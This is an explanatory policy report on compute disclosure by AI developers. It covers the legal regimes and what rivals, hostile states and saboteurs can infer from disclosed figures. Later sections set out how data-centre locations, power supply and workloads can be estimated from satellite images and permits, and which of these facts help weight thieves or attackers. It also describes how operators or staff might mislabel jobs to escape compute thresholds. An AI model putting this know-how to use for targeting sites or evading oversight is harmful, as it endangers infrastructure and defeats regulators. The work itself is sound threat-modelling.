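# Compute disclosure by AI developers: what adversaries can learn from it, how operators can game it, and what safeguards it needs

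## What does a compute disclosure contain, and who might exploit it?

A compute disclosure is a statement of how much computing power, or "compute", an AI developer has or uses. The developer may make it to a regulator, an auditor or the public. Some disclosures give one number for one model, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Others describe a whole company, giving the number of chips it runs, the share of them that serves customers and the locations of its data centres. The European Union requires developers to notify it when a model passes a certain size. California uses a size threshold to decide which companies its AI safety law covers, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Several American proposals from 2026 would go further and have companies report what they use their chips for.

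Governments ask for these figures because computing power is a rough early sign of how capable a model will be. But a rival firm, a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur may learn more from a disclosure than the regulator intended. The company that files the report, here called the operator, may also have reasons to make its figure look smaller or more respectable than it is. Guarding against both problems at once is hard because a detailed report is harder to falsify but also more useful to a spy.

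### Counting operations and counting chips

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. Training a model means feeding it data and adjusting its parameters (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output) until its predictions improve. Each adjustment requires operations, and training compute is the total number of them. This total is so large that people write it in powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, which is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

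FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. One A100 running for a week executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 1,000 of them would need roughly a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would need longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of their top speed, a plausible figure for a large run, they would need about two and a half years.

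Companies mostly track their compute in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), because the software that assigns jobs to chips already records them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a public disclosure based on such a log, with an entry for each job. Its sample entries include Nvidia's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2, some of which do much more computation in an hour than others. So analysts convert everything to a common chip, usually the H100. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly three times as many as an A100, which makes an A100-hour equivalent to about a third of an H100-hour. Newer chips gain most of their speed at lower precision, so a company's total in H100-equivalents depends on the precision it uses for the conversion.

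Under the same 40 per cent assumption, 10^25 FLOP is about 7 million H100-hours and 10^26 FLOP is about 70 million. American export law uses another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP close to 16,000.

### Why regulators settled on compute

A regulator overseeing the most powerful models first has to identify them, preferably before anyone uses them. Compute helps with this because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and the size of its prediction errors. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that early versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored near zero on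 arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored.

Developers can also estimate compute early, because they have to reserve chips before training starts. They can't test what a model can do until it exists, or count its users until it is released. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high compute threshold leaves out universities and small firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are detectable because they need buildings that draw a lot of power, and that governments can deny a buyer advanced chips, which they can't do with ideas.

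Compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as an initial filter that triggers closer examination, with capability tests deciding what precautions a model needs. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that rate held from mid-2024, when the EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer in December 2026 could achieve the performance that required 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 with about a tenth of the compute, and would not have to give notification on that ground.

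Heim and Koessler say that compute is relatively hard to circumvent, since a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it. These two claims deserve more suspicion than the other advantages they list. Outside verification is so far little more than a possibility. Ansari reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that all of them relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Developers also have no shared standard for which operations to include in the total.

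### Four kinds of disclosed fact

The term "compute disclosure" covers at least four kinds of information, which differ in their uses and risks.

**The training compute of one model** is the figure on which the legal thresholds are based. It describes a finished or planned product, and outsiders can often estimate it without a disclosure once the model is public.

**A company's total chips** set a ceiling on what it could do next. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, whatever their use. Ansari gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. That computing speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

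The **allocation by purpose** gives the fraction of a company's compute that goes to safety research, to research that makes models more capable, and to inference, which means running a finished model for customers or the company's own staff. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies publish this breakdown regularly and let auditors check it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a milder version in which developers would tell the federal government, in confidence, what share of their compute goes to research that AI systems carry out autonomously.

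A compute disclosure can include the **location and power supply of data centres**, some of which is already public through planning files and electricity contracts. The executive order called for the location of each large cluster as well as its capacity. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, but the article is weak evidence for what would be a notable rule.

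A reader can combine these facts to put a ceiling on the size of a training run that the company has kept secret. Suppose a company discloses that it runs the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and that 66 per cent of its compute goes to capabilities research, the share in one of Dean and Larsen's invented examples. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so the research share comes to roughly 145 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, that is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest single run the company could have completed in the quarter with that share. The real run would be smaller, because the company will have spent much of the time on smaller experiments. An auditor can use the same arithmetic to check whether a declared training run and the other declared uses add up to the capacity of the chips.

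### The rules in December 2026

The table sets out the main regimes and proposals that bear on compute reporting, including one that no longer applies.

| Regime and status | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; in force | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | That a model meets the threshold; serious incidents | European Commission | The Commission publishes a list of such models; it protects trade secrets |
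| California SB 53; in force | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incidents, summaries of risk assessments; no figure for compute | State Office of Emergency Services, and the public | Framework yes, incident reports no |
| New York RAISE Act; effective 1 January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Safety framework and incidents, on terms close to California's | State regulator, and the public | Framework yes, incident reports no |
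| US Executive Order 14110; revoked January 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of very large clusters | Planned and current training, security of the model, test results; location and capacity of clusters | US Department of Commerce | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation; proposals of August and October 2026 | August text: developers above 10^26 FLOP that spend $100 million a year on training | Use of AI in developing new models; in the August text, quarterly shares of compute | Federal government | August text: confidential, with public summaries on safety and oversight |
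| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094); bill | Developers of high-impact models, except fully open-source ones | Training data, known limits, compute used in training | Federal Trade Commission, and the public | In part |
| US export rule on remote access; in force since 19 November 2026 | Exporters of advanced chips, or the American companies that receive them | Chips that go to five countries under an exemption | US Department of Commerce | No |

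Under the European threshold, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its provider can argue otherwise. Providers of such models must test them, reduce their risks and secure them against theft. Heim and Koessler compare these duties with those in the American order, which applied from a threshold ten times higher. Reporting under the order never became routine. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for mandatory reports on frontier models and computing clusters (Insurance Journal, 2024), but President Trump revoked the order four months later.

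The state laws use compute to determine which developers have duties, but do not then require them to disclose it. A developer in California, for example, must know whether it has passed 10^26 operations but need not publish the number. Money can serve as a second test. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported in May 2026 that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wanted federal review for companies that spend $100 million a year on compute for frontier models or earn $500 million a year from AI, and likened this to California's threshold. By August, ARI's blueprint instead required both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of yearly spending on training, so a company below either threshold would be exempt. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the start date of New York's law. The Institute for Security and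 Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the California and New York laws.

The same advocacy group made another proposal in October. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes it as a framework that would give Washington a closer look at how AI is used to develop new models. The August blueprint covers the same subject and follows the timetable of corporate financial reporting. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of any material change in how far they have automated their research. Both proposals come from a private group and are not binding.

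Of the bills in Congress, H.R. 8094 comes closest to a public compute disclosure. Its sponsors, who include Rep. Sara Jacobs, want the public to have details such as the computing power used in training, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would decide what developers file with it and what they publish (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In September, four senators from both parties announced another transparency bill, which the same commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

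The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which already contained sections on disclosure and third-party audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that part as a separate bill. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting it, and Obernolte had not signed on. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so the rewritten text may matter more than the original. A duty to report on AI-run research would probably push companies towards disclosing some figure for how they allocate compute, though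 the reported changes do not mention one.

Under a June 2026 order, the executive branch has a separate arrangement for testing models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Outsiders therefore also don't know whether developers hand over compute figures as part of it.

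That leaves the export rule, which regulates compute through chip sales, as the newest binding federal measure in this area. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the total is counted across linked data centres, and that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-based companies on condition of reporting. Law firms disagree about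 who must report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the duty to the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns it to the recipients, every month.

### The adversaries

A threat model lists who might attack a system, what they want and what resources they have. For compute disclosure, that list has to include the people who write the disclosure.

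| Adversary | Goal | Information or means | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firm | Learn a competitor's plans and costs | Training totals, allocation shares and their changes from one report to the next | Loss of trade secrets; rivals copy a successful bet or speed up |
| Hostile state | Judge how far ahead a country's developers are; choose targets for theft or attack | The same figures, site locations and power data, plus its own intelligence | Espionage, attacks on data centres, a faster arms race |
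| Criminal or saboteur | Money or disruption | Addresses, power supply, details of hardware and software | Extortion, stolen models, outages |
| The operator itself | Stay below a threshold, or look more cautious than it is | Control of the logs, the categories and the choice of what to publish | The regulator overlooks a powerful model; the public trusts a false figure |
| Staff acting without the leadership's knowledge | Finish a forbidden or unapproved project, or take a model | Spare capacity, job labels, access to the logs | The company files a false report in good faith |

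Ansari sorts adversaries differently, into commercial actors, well-resourced groups outside government and nation states, because the question is how much tampering a chip must withstand. Ansari concludes that hardware should show signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, since no chip will resist a determined state forever. For a written disclosure, what an adversary wants from the number matters more. Rivals, spies and saboteurs want it to be accurate, while a dishonest operator wants other people to believe an inaccurate one.

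An organisation can both misreport its own compute and exploit what others disclose. Every developer that files a report also reads its rivals' reports, and a company that expects competitors to understate their figures has a motive to understate its own. States can play both roles too, since a government that benefits from hidden computing power in one country may also study the figures published in another. The November export rule exists because American officials think companies in China have been renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that faced allegations of helping to supply such chips to China. The Commerce Department put it on its trade blacklist on 23 November.

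Staff have their own row because the usual remedy, in which a regulator asks the chief executive to sign the report, doesn't catch misreporting by staff. The chief executive can sign honestly, unaware that an engineer has labelled a training job as customer service. Catching the false label requires checking the logs themselves.

Keeping the filings confidential changes which of these adversaries a government has to worry about most. It keeps the numbers from rivals, and ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and hold the filings under security controls that match their sensitivity. But a single agency would then hold the quarterly research figures of every leading American developer, so a foreign intelligence service that now has to break into several companies could try to break into that agency instead.

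## What can competitors learn from published compute figures?

A rival reading a compute disclosure wants to know how the developer built its last model, what that model costs to run and when the next one will arrive. A single compute figure seldom answers any of these questions, but it becomes more useful when the rival combines it with public information such as the model's price, speed and test scores.

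### Working backwards from a training total

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token, and training one takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, run the token through the model. The other four work out how each parameter contributed to the error, so that the software can adjust it. This gives a widely used approximation:

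C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Anyone who knows two of these can calculate the third.

Suppose a company discloses that it trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. From the model's speed and price, a rival estimates that it uses 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) on each token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so dividing 5 × 10^25 by 6 × 2 × 10^11 gives about 42 trillion tokens, or 210 for each parameter. By a common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter produce the best model for a fixed training budget. The rival can infer that the company deliberately trained a small model for a long time, which costs more at first but makes the model cheaper to serve. The rival also learns roughly how much text the company collected or generated.

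H.R. 8094, the transparency bill in Congress, covers training data as well as compute. If developers had to publish the number of training tokens, a rival could reverse the calculation and solve for the number of parameters. The rival could then estimate the cost of serving the model, because running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. For the invented model, a million tokens would need 4 × 10^17 FLOP, or a little over half an hour on one H100 running at 20 per cent of its top speed. Multiplying that time by the price of a chip-hour gives a rough floor for the company's prices, which would help a competitor plan a price cut.

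The rival's estimate of the token count is only as accurate as its guess at the number of parameters. If the true number of parameters is between 100 and 400 billion, the token count could be anywhere from 21 trillion (at 400 billion parameters) to 83 trillion (at 100 billion). Several features of recent models add to the uncertainty.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The formula still works if N is the number of active parameters, those used on a given token. But it then can't be used to work out the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory the model needs.

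Reinforcement learning complicates the estimate further. In this stage the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the formula doesn't fit. If 30 per cent of the invented model's compute went to reinforcement learning, the estimate for the initial training text would fall from 42 to 29 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, wrote in a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind that compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Compute for the initial training was growing four- to fivefold a year. The faster growth can't last long, but if even part of it continued into 2026, a published total now combines initial training and reinforcement learning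 in unknown proportions.

Synthetic data, which is training text written by other models, also makes the total harder to interpret. The European rules count the compute used to generate it, while Biden's executive order did not. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4, a small model that relied heavily on it, took about a quarter as much compute as the model's initial training. Distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, can make the total much more misleading. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute used to train that model. A rival who sees a surprisingly low total can't tell whether the company has found a better method or distilled a larger model.

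### Efficiency as a trade secret

Developers guard their algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability they get from a given amount of compute. It depends on details of model design, data selection and training that they no longer publish. Competitors can compare a model's compute total with its test scores to see how well those methods work, though the total doesn't reveal the methods themselves.

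Suppose two companies release models with the same scores, and the disclosures show that one used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 6 × 10^25. The second company learns that it used three times as much compute for the same result. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, the rate cited earlier, that gap amounts to about 14 months of progress. The second company still doesn't know what its competitor did, but it knows that a more efficient method exists, and it can move researchers onto the problem or try to hire the competitor's staff.

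OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering, is an example of what rivals might have learned from such a figure. Epoch AI compares it with GPT-4o, the model on which it was probably based. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics test. Epoch AI, which is guessing from outside the company, thinks the extra training took less than 10 per cent of the compute of GPT-4o's initial training, and that using the same amount for more initial training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI had announced that it used reinforcement learning, but an official compute figure would have shown its rivals how little compute the method needed.

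The secret might not have lasted long anyway. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a reasoning model within months without any such disclosure. An experimental version, R1-Zero, improved from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition during training that used about a fifth as much compute as the initial training of the underlying model. A compute figure would probably have saved competitors some weeks of doubt about whether the approach was affordable, which is valuable in this industry but worth much less than the method itself.

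Efficiency comparisons are also misleading when test scores depend on more than training. Giving a model a web browser or a place to run code can raise its scores with no additional training compute. A rival that overlooks this will overestimate the developer's training method.

### Spotting a launch in a series of reports

A single allocation figure describes a company's priorities over some past period, but a series of figures also shows changes, such as a rise in the training share during a large training run. Epoch AI notes that companies spend the research compute for a model several months before they release it, so a rival who sees that rise may have months of warning before the release.

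Suppose a company runs the equivalent of a million H100s and publishes its allocation every month. The share for large training runs rises from 15 per cent to 40 per cent for three months, then drops back. The extra 25 percentage points amount to about 550 million H100-hours. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed during initial training, below the 40 per cent used in the earlier examples. At those speeds, the new run would use between 2.9 and 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company's last model took 5 × 10^25, its rivals should expect a successor with roughly six to fourteen times the training compute. Epoch AI assumes only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, so the same chip-hours would mean a smaller total.

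When the share of a developer's compute used for training falls and the share used for inference starts to rise, a model launch is probably close. This is useful to competitors because customers move to new models quickly. *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026) quotes the company's statement that models released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. A competitor with a few months' notice could release its own model earlier or sign customers to long contracts before the launch.

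How much a rival learns depends heavily on how often the figures appear and how finely they break down the compute. An annual report on the same invented company would give an average training share of 21 per cent, and might come out after the launch. Delay and rounding would weaken the signal further. Reporting training runs and research as one figure would also hide much of the jump. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites Epoch's earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and a minority to final training runs. By contrast, if the job-by-job log that Dean and Larsen propose were fully public, it would list the training run as its own entry, and rivals would not have to infer it.

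### What Anthropic's IPO filing gave away

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus (an S-1) with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026, ahead of a planned stock-market listing. The law required it to describe its finances. No rule required it to disclose how it allocated its compute, but analysts still worked out a rough allocation.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) starts from the company's total bill for compute and infrastructure. It subtracts the cost of serving customers, which accountants call the cost of revenue, and an estimate of the most that free access to Claude could have cost. The remainder covers training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

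| Item | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total bill ($bn) | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Minus the cost of revenue ($bn) | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Minus the highest estimate for free use of Claude ($bn) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Leaves at least this much for training, research and internal use ($bn) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Highest possible share for serving customers | 44% | 27% |
| Lowest possible share for training, research and internal use | about 51% | 66% |

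The serving share is a maximum, presumably because the cost of revenue can include items other than compute. The 66 per cent figure is a minimum because the estimate for free access is deliberately high. A rival learns from the table that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, while its spending on serving customers slightly more than doubled.

These are shares of spending, and shares of chip-hours could be different because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD at different prices. The filing doesn't break down capacity by chip or state it in gigawatts. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A competitor therefore can't divide the $5.93 billion between final training runs, experiments and Anthropic's engineers using Claude to write code, which is the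 division that matters for predicting the next model.

A week later the company amended the filing to add its third quarter, which let readers estimate its compute spending for each quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, and Tom's Hardware gives revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute, so the company spent about $5.6 billion on compute that quarter. Subtracting this from the first-half total leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports compute spending of $18.81 billion for the nine months to September. Subtracting the first half gives $9.9 billion for the third quarter, the same figure as in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

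The bill grew by 77 per cent in one quarter, while revenue grew by 47 per cent. That jump gives a competitor only poor evidence of a huge training run. Anthropic said that about $5 billion of the third-quarter cost was for compute rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than compute under its long contracts, so the number of chips must have grown more slowly than the bill. It also said that customers wanted more than it could supply. Anthropic may have used the extra chips to serve those customers, train a model or both.

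The filing revealed more about the future. It lists contracts with their sizes and dates, and the amended version puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months of September. One contract, for Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, should reach full capacity in December 2026 at about $3.1 billion a month. Each quarter at that rate would cost almost as much as all of Anthropic's compute did in the third quarter. Rivals can use these dates to estimate when Anthropic will have room for a much larger training run, and suppliers can use them too. The Tribune quotes Anthropic's expectation that its use of short-term compute will "continue to increase in the near term", which could weaken its position when it negotiates prices with suppliers.

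Perhaps the most useful disclosure for competitors was a warning about AI progress rather than a compute figure. Rijo reports a new passage in the risk factors saying that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors are entitled to such warnings, which competitors can also read.

### How much did outsiders already know?

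Supporters of disclosure can reply that developers lose little secrecy, because analysts already estimate most of these numbers. The loss depends on how much a reader learns from the disclosure beyond what was already available. That amount is quite different for a company's total spending and for the training compute of one model.

Anthropic's compute total for 2025 can be checked against an earlier outside estimate. Before Anthropic filed its draft prospectus, Epoch AI had taken two figures from reports in The Information: $4.1 billion for training, and a gross margin of 40 per cent on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion. Training and serving together come to $6.8 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts the figure in the draft prospectus at $7.3 billion, so the outside estimate was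 about 7 per cent too low.

That supports the objection, though most of the information came from leaks, and nobody deduced the $4.1 billion from Claude's behaviour. Even monthly figures had come out. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* relayed the writer Ed Zitron's account of Anthropic's spending with Amazon for every month of 2025 up to September, which totalled $2.66 billion. But leaks are irregular, and a competitor can't be sure they are right. A prospectus carries legal penalties for false statements, and a listed company has to report every quarter.

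Estimates of physical capacity are less exact. In September 2026, Epoch AI published the following estimates of the capacity that five leading developers had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Developer | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
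| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes two ways of estimating OpenAI's computing capacity. The first starts from the electrical capacity OpenAI had disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, divided the power among the chip types and converted the result to the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. The second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gave a similar figure of 1.64 million.

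Google publishes no such figure for DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Epoch AI had to estimate all of Google's chips, subtract those not yet running and then guess DeepMind's share, which it puts at between a third and two-thirds. It calls its equivalent figure for Meta rough. An official allocation from either company would replace a guess, so both would reveal more by publishing than OpenAI would.

The power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, is an estimate from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors. So rivals do make such estimates of each other, but the estimates can be unreliable. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute when measured by power, but about 42 per cent when measured by reported cloud spending in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips, but can't say which. The prospectus doesn't resolve this,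 since it gives costs without chip counts.

A reader can try to estimate the number of chips from the costs. Epoch AI uses rental prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour for long contracts signed in 2025. At those prices, Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 would pay for an average of 1.3 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. This range is narrower than Epoch AI's only because the calculation treats the price as known. Anthropic also uses a mix of cheaper specialised chips and expensive short-term rentals, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

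Disclosures by other companies also help to narrow the estimates. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that only two customers each provided more than 10 per cent of its revenue in early 2026. Epoch AI thinks they were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, and concludes that Meta was then paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year. Developers also announce their own compute figures when a large number would impress investors. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* lists Anthropic's statement that its lease of a SpaceXAI site covers more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk's claim that another of his sites has 550,000 in operation.

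Outside estimates of individual models' training compute are much worse. Epoch AI's database contains more than 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes how it estimates compute when developers publish no total, either from a model's architecture and training data, as in the formula above, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Estimates labelled "Confident" should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" to within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" to within a factor of 30.

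Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, generally publish none of these inputs. Newer training methods widen the gap, and Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its totals, so even a good estimate may cover different operations from an official figure.

Errors of this size make the inferences a rival would most like to draw unreliable. If an outside estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, the 42 trillion tokens in the first example could be anywhere from 14 to 125 trillion. The threefold gap in efficiency, worth 14 months of progress, could be entirely estimation error. Competitors would therefore learn a lot from an exact official total, even though analysts have published an estimate for the same model. Anthropic's annual compute bill was less revealing, because press readers already knew it to within 10%.

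Some competitors don't need the analysts or the disclosures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and compete with it. SpaceXAI does too. Each knows how many chips it rents to Anthropic and when the next batch is due, but not necessarily what runs on them. OpenAI and smaller developers can't see these contracts, so they probably learned the most from the prospectus.

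## What can hostile states and attackers learn, and does it make a race more dangerous?

A hostile state has two main uses for compute figures. It can use them to choose a target, which requires facts about individual buildings, or to judge a country's lead, which requires totals. A disclosure that is harmless for one purpose may therefore be useful for the other.

### What the details of a site give away

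A spy targeting an AI data centre mainly wants the model weights, the file of trained parameters, because anyone who copies that file has the model without paying to train it. A saboteur would rather interrupt a training run, and an army may want to destroy the building. The same four facts about a site matter to all three, but to different degrees.

| Fact about the site | Value to a thief of model weights | Value to someone who wants to damage the site | Can outsiders find it already? |
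|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Small if the theft happens over a network, larger if it involves staff | Essential | Usually, for the largest sites |
| Power supply and cooling | Small | Shows how much the site depends on equipment outside the building | Often, from permits and satellite images |
| Chip type | Suggests whether the site can train or run a leading model | Shows how expensive and slow replacement would be | Often, as a guess from the owner and opening date |
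| Workload | Shows whether valuable weights are there, and when | Shows what an attack would interrupt | Seldom |

The workload, meaning what the chips are working on, deserves the most protection. A site training an unreleased model can look like one storing a retailer's records from the air, but an attacker who knows the workloads can tell them apart. A company that publishes the share of its whole fleet used for training doesn't reveal which sites do the training, but it would if it published that share for each site.

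For defenders, the power and cooling equipment matters as much as the server halls. Mint's *Decoded*, drawing on the security researcher Connor Martin, notes that a site can stop working when this equipment fails even if every server is intact. Most of the industry's security standards deal with intruders on foot. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, suggests protective screens around generators and cooling units, and netting to obstruct observation from the air (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, an article from Scientific American in Ukrainian).

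### How much is visible from outside

Epoch AI also runs a public database of individual data centres, launched in November 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts learn of a site from news, company announcements, social media or their earlier databases, and then find it on satellite images. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They use permits to fill in what the images leave out. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often includes the number of generators, their capacity and the site's blueprints.

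The analysts then estimate the computers' electrical power from the cooling equipment, since servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. They counted seven cooling towers on one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model converted this into 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The cooling water flow given in a permit for the building implies about 212 megawatts.

An outsider who knows a site's power can estimate how many chips it holds. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips for OpenAI, Epoch AI compared six sources and estimated 147 megawatts per building. Its usual allowance for cooling and other losses leaves about 105 megawatts for the computers. Nvidia rates the chips in its GB200 servers at up to 1,200 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network. The result is about 50,000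 chips per building, or 400,000 across the eight buildings. This rough estimate is about 11 per cent below the site's announced target of 450,000, as listed in State of AI Report's *Compute Index*.

Companies often publish their chip counts, so outsiders don't have to work them out. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene in one quarter, and OpenAI has announced 35,000 for a Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

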